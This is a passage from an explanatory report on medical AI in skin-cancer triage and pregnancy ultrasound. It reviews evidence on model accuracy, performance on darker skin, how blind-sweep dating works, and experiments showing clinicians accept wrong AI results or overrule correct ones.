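Evidence on clinicians using models is even scarcer. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* found that models alone performed about as well as conventional dermoscopy. It had only one set of results on clinicians using a model, which it describes as preliminary.

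The most encouraging result comes from a 2023 German study by Winkler and colleagues, which Walton and colleagues include. Dermatologists examined 228 pigmented lesions in person, then reconsidered their decisions after seeing Moleanalyzer Pro's result.

| | Melanomas detected, of 38 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31 | 88.9% |
| Dermatologist alone | 32 | 72.1% |
| Dermatologist with the model | 38 | 83.7% |

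Together, the dermatologists and the model detected more melanomas than either did alone, and raised fewer false alarms than the dermatologists did without help. With the model's help, the dermatologists would also have removed 84 harmless moles instead of 104. The combination did better because the dermatologists and the model tended to miss different melanomas, and the dermatologists could use information from the examination that the model lacked.

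The study included only 38 melanomas and no other skin cancers, and very few patients had dark skin. Experiments covered later, in which researchers made a model give wrong advice, show that clinicians don't always combine the two judgements so well.

### Does it work on darker skin?

Researchers usually describe skin colour using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, very fair skin that burns easily, to type VI, the darkest. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on skin of types V and VI. These included one basal cell carcinoma, one intraepidermal carcinoma and one actinic keratosis, and DERM flagged all three.

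One cancer provides almost no evidence about sensitivity, because a model that missed half of all cancers on dark skin would still have a 50% chance of detecting it. NIHR ARC KSS found similar sensitivity across skin types in the government evaluation but calls that analysis exploratory and recommends repeating it with more patients.

The evidence on false alarms is stronger, because almost all the lesions were benign. DERM correctly cleared 39 of 88 benign lesions on dark skin (44%). Version B assessed 64 of the 94 lesions, and it cleared 70–73% of benign lesions across all skin types. If both versions had worked as well on dark skin as on other skin, they would have cleared about 65% of the benign lesions on dark skin. People with darker skin therefore seem to have faced more unnecessary referrals, although staff did not record skin type for 44% of lesions in the study.

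#### Why so few cancers make the question hard to answer

Skin cancer is less common in people with dark skin, and the studies include few patients who have it. By a rough calculation, measuring a sensitivity of 95% to within five percentage points requires about 73 cancers. At one cancer per 94 lesions, researchers would need about 6,900 lesions on dark skin. Only 2% of the lesions with a recorded skin type were on dark skin, so a study of ordinary referrals would need about 350,000 lesions. By the company's latest count, DERM had assessed just over 230,000 NHS patients in total.

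The calculation is based on a single cancer, so it could be very inaccurate, but it explains why waiting for more routine data is slow. Researchers could recruit more patients in areas where more people have dark skin, or combine data from many hospitals. Skin Analytics lists a multicentre study of DERM on darker skin tones among its publications.

More data of the same kind would still leave a gap, because DERM's approved use excludes the palms, the soles and under the nails, where people with dark skin are most likely to develop melanoma. Patients with lesions in these places go straight to a dermatologist, so DERM can neither wrongly clear their lesions nor speed up their diagnosis. Thomas and colleagues add that patients with darkly pigmented skin often have more advanced melanoma when diagnosed and are more likely to die of it.

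Other research has often ignored skin tone. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* covers four earlier reviews of tools for self-screening and primary care, and only one discussed it. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows NHS services to use DERM, with a professional's review for some patients, while researchers collect more evidence.

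### When the GP is both user and reviewer

Devices for primary care are used before referral, earlier than DERM. The same doctor judges that a lesion looks suspicious, operates the device, reads its result and decides whether to refer.

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared one such device, DermaSensor, in January 2024. According to NHS England, it is intended to help decide whether to refer patients aged 40 and over with lesions suggestive of skin cancer. The main study, led by the Mayo Clinic, enrolled over 1,000 patients at 22 centres. The device detected 96% of 224 cancers, according to Clinical Trials Arena's trade news report *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool*.

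A sensitivity of 96% means the device missed about nine cancers. This figure doesn't measure how many harmless lesions the device flagged, which determines how many referrals it could prevent. It also doesn't measure how many patients with cancer a GP would refer after seeing the result, because that depends on whether the GP follows the device.

Suppose a group of GPs notices 90 of every 100 skin cancers among their patients and uses the device on those 90, and it flags 86. If the GPs refer only the flagged lesions, four patients lose a referral they would otherwise have had, and the ten whose cancers the GPs never noticed do not benefit. If the GPs refer all 90 whatever the result, those four patients are still referred, but the device does not reduce referrals. It can find extra cancers only if GPs also use it on lesions they would otherwise have left alone.

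A GP is also less able than a dermatologist to recognise when the device is wrong. GPs named the exact diagnosis in their referrals for 22.5% of the biopsied lesions in Greater Manchester, about a third of the dermatologists' rate, although a good referral does not require an exact diagnosis. If a GP accepts a false negative, no specialist sees the patient unless the patient comes back.

Models designed for this setting vary in accuracy by type of cancer. One review covered by *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* found an average sensitivity of 84.2% for melanoma and 83.7% for basal cell carcinoma, but only 60.3% for squamous cell carcinoma. A GP who relied on a negative result from such a model would miss about two in five squamous cell carcinomas. DERM's makers aim for it to detect at least 95% of them.

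## How does it work in pregnancy ultrasound?

Blind-sweep models mostly estimate how far along a pregnancy is. The result is a number of days, so there is no flagged case for a clinician to confirm. Some clinics in Zambia already write the model's due date directly onto women's antenatal cards. If a model reports breech position, twins or a low placenta, a trained sonographer can look again. Nearly all the research on both kinds of result tests the model alone. The few studies that measured how clinicians respond to a model's output were small and took place outside routine care.

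### From sweep to result

In a conventional scan, a sonographer finds exact cross-sections of the fetus's head, abdomen and thigh bone, then measures them. Learning to do this takes months of supervised practice. With a blind sweep, the midwife doesn't have to find these cross-sections. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* (Swarray Deen, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure for midwives in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The midwife follows a video on the device and slides the probe from the bottom of the woman's abdomen to the top three times, then from left to right three times. Each sweep usually takes about ten seconds.

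Researchers published a six-sweep protocol in 2011, and *Automated interpretation of prenatal ultrasound using a predefined acquisition protocol* (2019) tested whether software could use scans from these sweeps to count fetuses, date the pregnancy and determine the fetus's position. According to that paper, any health worker can learn the protocol within two hours. Training in later studies ranged from a brief demonstration to a full day.

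Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues (2022), in *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*, explain how Google's models turn the video into a result. The dating model divides each sweep into clips of 24 frames, about one second each, and estimates the age of the pregnancy in days from each clip, along with how uncertain that estimate is. The model learned directly from videos of pregnancies whose age was already known, so it doesn't measure the head or any other part of the fetus.

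The software then averages the clips, giving more weight to those with less uncertainty:

estimated age = sum of (clip's estimate ÷ clip's variance) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ clip's variance)

The variance is the square of the clip's typical error. Suppose one clip shows the head clearly and gives an estimate of 200 days with a typical error of 4 days, while a less clear clip gives 212 days with a typical error of 8. The clear clip counts four times as much, so the weighted average is 202.4 days instead of the simple average of 206. Averaging reduces errors that vary from clip to clip, but it can't remove an error that affects every clip, such as one caused by a fetus that is unusually small for its age.

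The position model analyses each sweep as a whole and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the fetus is not to be head-down. The software combines the scores from all the sweeps and compares the result with a threshold. Gomes and colleagues chose the threshold that made sensitivity and specificity equal on a separate set of scans. A service more worried about missing a breech baby than about unnecessary referrals would need a lower threshold. Both models can run on an ordinary Android phone without an internet connection and typically finish within three seconds of the end of a sweep.

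#### Checking the quality of a sweep

The dating model's estimate of its own uncertainty also works as a quality score. Gomes and colleagues found that the model dated pregnancies more accurately from clips with high scores. In their examples, high-scoring clips showed the fetal head or abdomen, while low-scoring clips showed no fetus. The model calculates a new score about once a second, so an app could prompt the midwife to redo a poor sweep while the woman is still there. Gomes and colleagues suggest this use but did not test whether midwives who saw the score made better sweeps.

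A midwife can get a clear picture from an incorrect sweep. *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* (2026) points out that existing models are typically built on the assumption that the operator has followed the protocol, so their accuracy on incorrect sweeps is not well understood. Suppose a model's estimate of the fetus's position depends partly on whether the head or the bottom appears first as the probe moves upwards. If the midwife sweeps downwards by mistake, a head-down fetus could look breech.

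### Why does a wrong date matter?

Midwives use the date to schedule tests, and doctors use it to decide how to treat early labour. It also affects how they interpret the size of the fetus. A fetus that seems small for 34 weeks may be a healthy fetus of 31 weeks with the wrong date, or it may be 34 weeks old and growing poorly. Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound*, note that clinicians need correct dates to diagnose preterm birth and to understand the causes of poor growth and stillbirth.

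Some treatments have a time limit. Pre-eclampsia, a disorder involving high blood pressure, kills about 46,000 women a year. WHO recommends low-dose aspirin for women at moderate or high risk, ideally starting before 20 weeks. If a woman is 19 weeks and 4 days pregnant and the model overestimates gestational age by four days, she will appear to be past 20 weeks. Errors of four days are typical in the studies below, but they would change the decision only for women close to the limit. Swarray Deen and colleagues plan to measure how reliably a model identifies women who are under 20 weeks.

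Without ultrasound, clinics often have to estimate gestational age from the date of the woman's last period. Gomes and colleagues left that date out of their reference standard in Zambia because they considered it less reliable there.

### What is there to confirm?

A sonographer can check a yes-or-no result such as breech by looking, but a reviewer who is told that a pregnancy is 203 days old can't tell from the number whether it is wrong. The model also estimates an age for every pregnancy, so there is no smaller group of flagged cases for reviewers to concentrate on. Swarray Deen and colleagues list as one of the system's potential benefits that the estimate "does not require expert review".

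A service could compare the model's estimate of gestational age with the date of the last period and arrange a full scan if the two differ by more than, say, two weeks. *Deep learning to estimate gestational age from fly-to cineloop videos* (Viswanathan, Pokaprakarn and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar way to check sonographers' measurements. Its model estimates gestational age from short videos recorded while a sonographer is measuring the fetus. A large difference between that estimate and the age calculated from the measurements can reveal a poor measurement.

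Such comparisons work best when the two dates tend to be wrong for different reasons. In Gomes and colleagues' study, the model's errors were correlated with those of standard measurements, presumably because both depend partly on the size of the fetus. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A date based on the last menstrual period doesn't depend on fetal size, so it provides a more independent check, though often a rougher one.

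Models that detect findings are less developed than those that estimate gestational age. The developers of one gestational-age tool told Healio (2024) that they were still working on models for fetal position, twins and the amount of amniotic fluid. A Gates Foundation (2025) presentation also lists the location of the placenta as an output of blind-sweep models.

*The application of artificial intelligence in blind ultrasound sweep diagnostics* (Schott, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 publications from before May 2025. It reports good results for breech position and fluid but little testing of whether blind sweeps can detect abnormalities. Doctors writing in the medical journal JAMA, quoted by Healio, advise caution about using AI to examine the fetus's anatomy, because the fetus moves unpredictably and its anatomy changes over time.

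### How can a clinic confirm a finding without a sonographer?

Gomes and colleagues tested their position model on 613 women in the third trimester. It flagged 61 of the 65 whose fetus was not head-down and wrongly flagged about 15 of the other 548. At term, only 3–4% of fetuses are not head-down, so a larger share of the flags would be false. If 35 of 1,000 women at term had a fetus that was not head-down, the model would flag about 33 of them and 26 other women. A sonographer who checked only the flagged women would scan 59 instead of 1,000. This would miss the same two cases as the model, but it would show that nearly half of the flagged women did not need special arrangements for the birth.

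If the clinic has no sonographer, it can confirm a finding in three main ways:

| Method | Who looks | New images? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral for a full scan | A sonographer at a hospital | Yes | The woman has to travel |
| Remote reading | A specialist elsewhere | No | A poor sweep can mislead both the model and the reader |
| Repeat sweep | The midwife and the model | Yes | The model may make the same mistake again |

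Referral has the best chance of correcting an error because a trained person takes new pictures. This can spare a wrongly flagged woman an unnecessary caesarean or hospital birth, but she has to make the trip before she learns that the flag was wrong. Women who can't make the trip get no confirmation.

#### Reading scans from a distance

A specialist who reads the scan remotely could correct a false alarm before the woman travels. In the SonoMobile programme in Nairobi's informal settlements, nurse-midwives scanned pregnant women and sent the images to sonographers, who reviewed them and wrote the reports. *Task sharing for increasing access to obstetric ultrasonography* describes the views of 61 people interviewed about the service, including their belief that it identified high-risk pregnancies sooner. These interviews can't show how often the sonographers' reports were right.

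A specialist can often interpret a blind sweep made by someone else. In *Testing telediagnostic obstetric ultrasound in Peru*, operators without ultrasound experience recorded sweeps from 126 women and sent them to the United States over a clinic's modest internet connection. The image quality was acceptable or excellent in all but one case. Quality was lower in Sierra Leone, where 81 health workers in seven facilities recorded 2,315 examinations with a smartphone-based device. Kumari and Meena (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* that only 83.8% of the sweeps were good enough for a model or a remote specialist. For the rest, about one in six, the woman would still need a new sweep or a referral.

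*Teleultrasound in obstetrics*, a systematic review from February 2026, found that the accuracy of remote ultrasound ranged from 68.7% to 98.6%, with many studies reporting more than 95%. Most studies measured the share of all cases classified correctly, which can hide missed abnormalities. In a randomised trial of 300 patients, remote reading was no worse than conventional ultrasound, but a sonographer held the probe while five specialists interpreted the images live. None of these results shows how well a remote specialist corrects a model, because the specialists read the scans themselves.

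#### Repeating the sweep

A second sweep is the cheapest option and can help if the first was poor. But if the model misread something unusual about the fetus, it may well misread it again, just as a repeat stool test in Fanshawe and colleagues' data missed a cancer that the first test had missed.

Repeating the scan some weeks later shows whether the fetus has changed position. A fetus that is breech at 32 weeks may turn head-down before birth, and one that is head-down may turn breech, so even a correct result can be out of date by the time labour begins.

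### How accurate are the dates?

Researchers usually report the mean absolute error, the average number of days by which estimates are too high or too low. The first large study enrolled 4,695 women in North Carolina and Zambia. According to Radiology Business, sonographers dated each pregnancy in the usual way and made blind sweeps with a cheap portable device at the same visit. Schott and colleagues report an error of 3.9 days for the model and 4.7 days for standard measurements. The comparison involved fewer than 4,695 women, because the researchers used many of the scans to train the model. The model's accuracy also appeared to hold for sweeps by novices in Zambia.

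In a 2024 study of 400 women in the same two places, sonographers first established the age of each pregnancy with an early scan (HealthDay's *AI-Enabled Device Allows Novices to Accurately Estimate Gestational Age*, 2024). At later visits, novices made the sweeps. They had one day of training, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2024), and the software showed them a video of each movement. Between 14 and 27 weeks, their average error was 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 for sonographers using expensive machines (AONL's *AI tool accurately estimates gestational age*).

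Google's researchers have since tested their model in Chicago and Nairobi. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports that five operators with no ultrasound experience scanned 385 women who were 16 to 36 weeks pregnant.

| Study | Who made the sweeps | Women compared | Model's error (days) | Standard scan's error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina and Zambia, first study | Sonographers | Part of 4,695 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
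| Gomes and colleagues | Sonographers, standard machine | 406 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Gomes and colleagues | Novices, standard machine | 112 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Gomes and colleagues | Novices, handheld device | 56 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| North Carolina and Zambia, 2024 | Novices, handheld device | 400 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Chicago and Nairobi, 2026 | Novices | 385 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

On average, the models were about as accurate as sonographers. The rows are not fully independent, because Google trained its model on scans from the North Carolina and Zambia project, and Gomes and colleagues also used that project's scans for testing. Errors tend to grow in the later weeks of pregnancy, which probably helps explain the low figures in the 2024 study.

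Scans by novices using a cheap handheld device most closely match the intended service, but Gomes and colleagues had only 56 women scanned this way. Allowing for chance, the model's average error in this group could have been up to 1.7 days larger than the sonographers', more than the one-day difference the researchers had decided to accept. The larger 2024 study provides much better evidence for this use.

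*Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports an average error of 2.55 days for blind sweeps, lower than any in the table. Kumari and Meena point out that only one of its 17 studies came solely from a low- or middle-income country, so the average may not apply to the clinics that need the models most.

#### Large errors and untested women

A model with a small average error can still misdate some pregnancies badly. In Gomes and colleagues' main group, the model's errors averaged 0.9 days in one direction, with a standard deviation of 5.3 days. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 6% of women would get a date that was wrong by more than ten days, and the midwife might not be able to tell from the result.

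The 2024 study also excluded women with twins, a known major fetal abnormality or a body mass index over 40. In a clinic without conventional ultrasound, a midwife may not know that a woman is carrying twins, so she could use the model on women unlike any in the study. Swarray Deen and colleagues' study does admit women with twins.

The reference standard is also uncertain, because nobody can observe gestational age directly. To account for this, Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, had two sonographers measure each fetus independently and allowed for their errors in the analysis. The uncertainty is greater where women have their first scan late, so some of the model's apparent error there may come from the reference date.

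#### Moving to a new clinic

Google's researchers adapted the model before the final test, using scans from 120 other women in Chicago. Kumari and Meena take this as a sign that a service can't assume a model will work in a new place without adjustment.

Training may matter as well. The model rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago, where the two operators had a handout, verbal instructions and a short demonstration. It rejected 1.8% in Nairobi, where the three operators had six hours of practical training. There were only five operators, so individual skill could explain the difference.

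### What has happened in clinics?

PIKABU, a Zambian programme described by Gazzetta and colleagues, uses the dating model in six antenatal clinics. Nurses, midwives and clinical officers check for a heartbeat on the screen, make the sweeps, and record the model's due date on the woman's card and in the clinic's register. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the combined probe and software in March 2026.

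This routine does not include confirmation by an expert. The researchers are evaluating whether patients and staff accept the service, whether clinics can fit it into a visit, and whether staff deliver it as planned. Those outcomes don't measure how many dates were wrong or whether the new dates led to better care.

The study in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa should provide better evidence on accuracy. It is designed to compare midwives' sweeps with sonographers' measurements for 969 women at 13 facilities. The model was trained on more than two million images from Australia, India and the UK. In a test on stored images from those countries, its average error was 1.7 days between 14 and 18 weeks. When Swarray Deen and colleagues published their plan in September 2026, nobody had tested the model prospectively in African pregnancies.

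The Sierra Leone study measured image quality and whether health workers and patients found the device acceptable, which most did. Kumari and Meena's review describes no study in which blind-sweep models improved the health of mothers or babies.

### What happens in hospital anomaly scans?

In the UK, a sonographer checks the fetus for 11 conditions between 18 and 20 weeks. Heart defects are easy to miss at this scan, and only 50.4% of British babies who have heart surgery were diagnosed before birth. The sonographer watches the picture throughout and can judge it without the model, unlike a midwife making a blind sweep.

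*Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)* (Day et al., 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance for this scan. Fifty-eight sonographers scanned 78 pregnant women, 26 of whom were carrying a fetus with a heart defect. Each woman had two scans, one by a sonographer using the AI tool and one by a sonographer without it. The sonographers did not know which fetuses had defects or that the trial was about the heart.

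The tool recognised 13 standard views in the live video, saved pictures of them, and took four measurements. AuntMinnie's *AI speeds up fetal ultrasound scan times* notes that the tool did not diagnose heart defects. The sonographer still had to decide whether the heart looked normal, so the trial did not test whether a person can correct a model's diagnosis.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
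| Heart defects detected, of 26 | 21 | 20 |
| False alarms about the heart, of 52 | 0 | 4 |
| Median scan time | 11.4 minutes | 19.7 minutes |

The clearest benefit was speed, and sonographers also reported less mental effort. The trial was designed only to rule out a 25-percentage-point fall in sensitivity, so it was too small to detect a modest change.

Both methods probably did better than they would in routine screening. Doctors had suspected a heart defect in 24 of the 26 affected fetuses before referring them, so the trial included few of the defects that sonographers normally miss. The pregnancies were also about 25 weeks along on average, several weeks past the usual time for the scan.

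The false-alarm results favour AI less when other organs are included. Sonographers using the tool wrongly suspected four problems outside the heart: two cases of club foot, one bowel abnormality and one cleft lip. Those without it made no such mistakes. Each method therefore produced four false suspicions in total. Three of the four with AI were in fetuses that also had a heart defect, so they don't appear as false positives in the paper's figures for all abnormalities.

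#### Approving the saved pictures

The trial included a confirmation step for the pictures. After each AI-assisted scan, the sonographer saw one picture of each view and could accept it or choose from eight others. Later, experts who did not know how each picture had been taken judged whether it was clinically acceptable.

The pictures that sonographers approved when using AI were often worse than those saved by hand. For one view of the spine, experts judged 15% of the approved pictures acceptable, compared with 55% of those saved without AI. For one of the main views of the heart's outflow, the figures were 51% and 79%.

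The sonographers may not always have had a good picture to choose. When researchers later used a newer model to select nine pictures from everything the tool had saved, and an experienced sonographer chose from those, the choices were more often acceptable for 11 of the 13 views. A reviewer can only correct an error if the software offers a better option or lets the reviewer take a new picture. The poor pictures did not measurably reduce the detection of heart defects, perhaps because sonographers had already examined the heart live. However, the pictures could mislead anyone who reviewed the scan afterwards.

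NEJM AI has since published the trial, according to King's College London's *AI could help sonographers identify abnormalities in unborn babies more quickly*. The same university is now recruiting for another randomised trial that will also assess costs (ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection*, 2026).

#### Models that judge the heart or check the sonographer

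Other researchers are building models that look for heart defects themselves. Kumari and Meena describe an international project, CAIFE, that plans to collect more than 16,000 scans to train models to distinguish normal hearts from abnormal ones. A sonographer using such a model would have a finding to confirm, but might accept a false all-clear, as readers usually did in the multi-reader study described earlier.

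Software can also check the sonographer's pictures after the scan. In 34 hospitals in Guizhou province, China, that used such a system, the share of first-trimester scans that met the full quality standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1% over three years. Kumari and Meena note that the researchers have not shown that the better pictures led to better diagnoses or healthier babies.

### How do clinicians respond to a model's date?

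Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested how clinicians use a model that estimates gestational age. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of 65 pregnancies, each from a single image of the fetal head. They worked first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the model's training data.

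| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimate helped the clinicians, but they would have done better by copying it every time. The further improvement with explanations was small enough to be due to chance. These errors are much larger than those in the blind-sweep studies because the clinicians could not measure anything, and sonographers do not normally date a pregnancy by eye. The clinicians may have relied on the model more than they would in their usual work.

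Nicolson and colleagues measured how far each clinician moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a clinician moves toward the model's estimate, from 0 if the clinician ignores it to 1 if the clinician adopts it. If a clinician first estimates 140 days, the model estimates 168 and the clinician then changes to 161, the weight of advice is 21 ÷ 28, or 0.75. The average was 0.65 when clinicians saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

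Moving towards the model's estimate is sensible only when that estimate is closer to the truth than the clinician's own. By that test, clinicians responded appropriately to 66% of the images when they had the estimate and 69% when they also had the explanation. In the last stage, they ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. Two gave an answer within the model's suggested two-week range for every image in both stages, so they never rejected its result. Another agreed with the model on only 29% of images at first and 37% after seeing explanations.

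Explanations also had opposite effects on different clinicians. One clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. That clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

Nicolson and colleagues looked at whether characteristics such as age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit from explanations. None did, although a study of ten people could easily miss a real pattern. However, clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved.

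## Why do clinicians accept wrong results and overrule right ones?

Experiments have shown that clinicians who review a model's result sometimes accept a wrong one and sometimes overrule a right one. In one experiment, experienced readers found far fewer of the cancers a model had missed when they could see its result. In another, radiologists dismissed cancers a model had correctly marked. Which mistake endangers patients depends on which cases the clinician reviews.

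| Cases reviewed | Accepting a wrong result leads to | Overruling a correct result leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | An unnecessary referral | Missed disease |
| Cleared cases | Missed disease | An unnecessary referral |
| Every case | Either | Either |

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, is therefore most dangerous when clinicians review cases the AI has cleared, as in the NHS skin service's second read. When they review only cases it has flagged, as in Scottish eye screening, trusting the model too little does more harm than trusting it too much. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that human review of AI output depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they are not always.

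### What happens when the model misses a cancer?

The most direct test comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms. Six weeks later, they read the same cases again with a commercial model, which marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the model had missed the cancer and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm. The model was right about the remaining 26 cancers and six normal mammograms.

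On the 14 cancers that the model missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the model to 39% with it. A typical reader missed about four of these cancers without the model and eight or nine with it, so roughly half of the misses with the model were due to its influence.

The readers also searched these images a little less. Their eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the model. Readings of images with no marks took a median of 25 seconds, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, so the difference is less than one glance per case. That seems too small to explain the whole loss. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the model had not marked it.

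A model can also improve accuracy by directing where a clinician looks. The radiology society RSNA (2025) reports that AI support helped radiologists detect more breast cancer and give more attention to suspicious areas. They looked at less of the breast overall, according to a summary in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. A narrower search helps when the model has marked the right place, but it could lead the radiologist to miss a cancer elsewhere.

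False alarms did not mislead Taib and colleagues' readers in the same way. On the 14 normal mammograms that the model had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% without the model to 39% with it. In one of these cases, six of the ten readers suspected cancer without the model and only two did with it, although the model had marked three regions. The model gave those regions scores of only 35, 35 and 10, which may have reassured the readers.

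Both results could also mean that readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round. They always read without the model first, so the experiment can't fully separate the model's influence from that general change. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience using AI and that the researchers tested only one company's software.

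#### Would the same happen with retinal and skin images?

A grader reading a retinal photograph, like a radiologist reading a mammogram, has to search a large image for small signs of disease, so an all-clear from the AI might make the grader search less thoroughly too. In a skin photograph, someone has already chosen the lesion and centred it, so the reader has less to search for. The AI's result could still sway the reader's judgement of whether the lesion looks harmless.

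The effect may be larger or smaller in real screening. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 20 mammograms that the model cleared showed cancer. In the invented eye service described earlier, only 40 of 8,115 cleared patients had the disease. Readers who had seen hundreds of correct all-clears might trust the next one more than the readers in the experiment did. But mistakes in the experiment could not harm patients, and readers may take more care when they could. The NHS dermatologists showed little deference to the model, overturning 36% of its benign results.

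Evidence on ultrasound is even more limited. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

In an earlier mammography experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, experience reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not eliminate it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell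 from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These drops are larger than the one Taib and colleagues found, partly because they measure something different. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice, so the drops include the loss of any help from correct advice. Their readers also had to choose the exact category, and a wrong category doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists, diagnosed pigmented lesions from images. They then saw a model's probabilities for seven diagnoses and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. When the researchers altered the probabilities for some images to favour a random wrong diagnosis, the typical participant's gain of 9.5 percentage points became a loss of 6.3 points.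 Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable.

Participants also changed fewer of their diagnoses when they were confident (14.7%) than when they were not (37.5%), although the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. Experts who disagreed with the model were less likely to accept its answer if they were confident, but the least experienced participants tended to accept it even when they were confident.

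*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) found much less harm. Participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, who named the disease in each image before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the newest of these experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They gave 153 primary care doctors a similar task, in which about a fifth of the model's suggestions were wrong, and found that the wrong ones did almost no harm. But wrong advice badly misled the 623 members of the public they asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles.

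| Participants | Correct without help, all images | Change when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues: mostly dermatologists | 63.6% | −6.3 points |
| Groh and colleagues: dermatologists | 27% | −1.2 points |
| Groh and colleagues: primary care doctors | 14% | −1.2 points |
| Xu and colleagues: primary care doctors | 11.5% | Close to zero |
| Xu and colleagues: the public | 69.7% | −14.6 to −21.1 points |

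Wrong advice reduced accuracy least where doctors were usually wrong already. When a doctor gets only one diagnosis in nine right, accuracy has little room to fall, so these small drops are weak evidence that primary care doctors resist bad advice. The tasks also differed, since the public chose between two answers while the primary care doctors had to name the disease.

Xu and colleagues tried to measure resistance more directly by counting "deferential" participants, who gave correct answers only when the model was right. They found more of them among 320 medical students than among the doctors. But this measure also depends on skill. Each doctor saw only two or three images with wrong advice. With an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each one correctly, about three-quarters of doctors would get them all wrong and count as deferential even if they ignored the model.

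Written explanations made the public trust the AI's advice more. When a language model explained the result, correct advice raised people's accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. When people saw only the result and a confidence score, the changes were 8.6 and 14.6 points. This could matter in services where a worker with little training in diagnosis reads the model's result. Specialists also vary in their response to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations made 34 of 76 dermatologists more accurate and 20 less accurate.

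#### Skin tone

AI advice can widen the gap in doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin even if the model works equally well on both. In a study by Groh and colleagues, doctors without AI help were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Suggestions from a model with similar accuracy on both widened the gap by about five points among primary care doctors, but did not clearly change it among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists may not know enough about how diseases look on dark skin to rule out a suggestion.

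In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the gap among primary care doctors instead shrank from 4.6 to 2.9 points, although the change could be due to chance. They think the results differ because their model was right about 79% of the time, while the one that widened the gap was right only 47% of the time. The gap figures combine cases with correct and wrong advice, so they can't show whether wrong advice misleads doctors more often on dark skin. Most of the images also showed rashes, and diagnosing a rash is a different task from judging a suspected cancer.

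### Why do clinicians dismiss correct flags?

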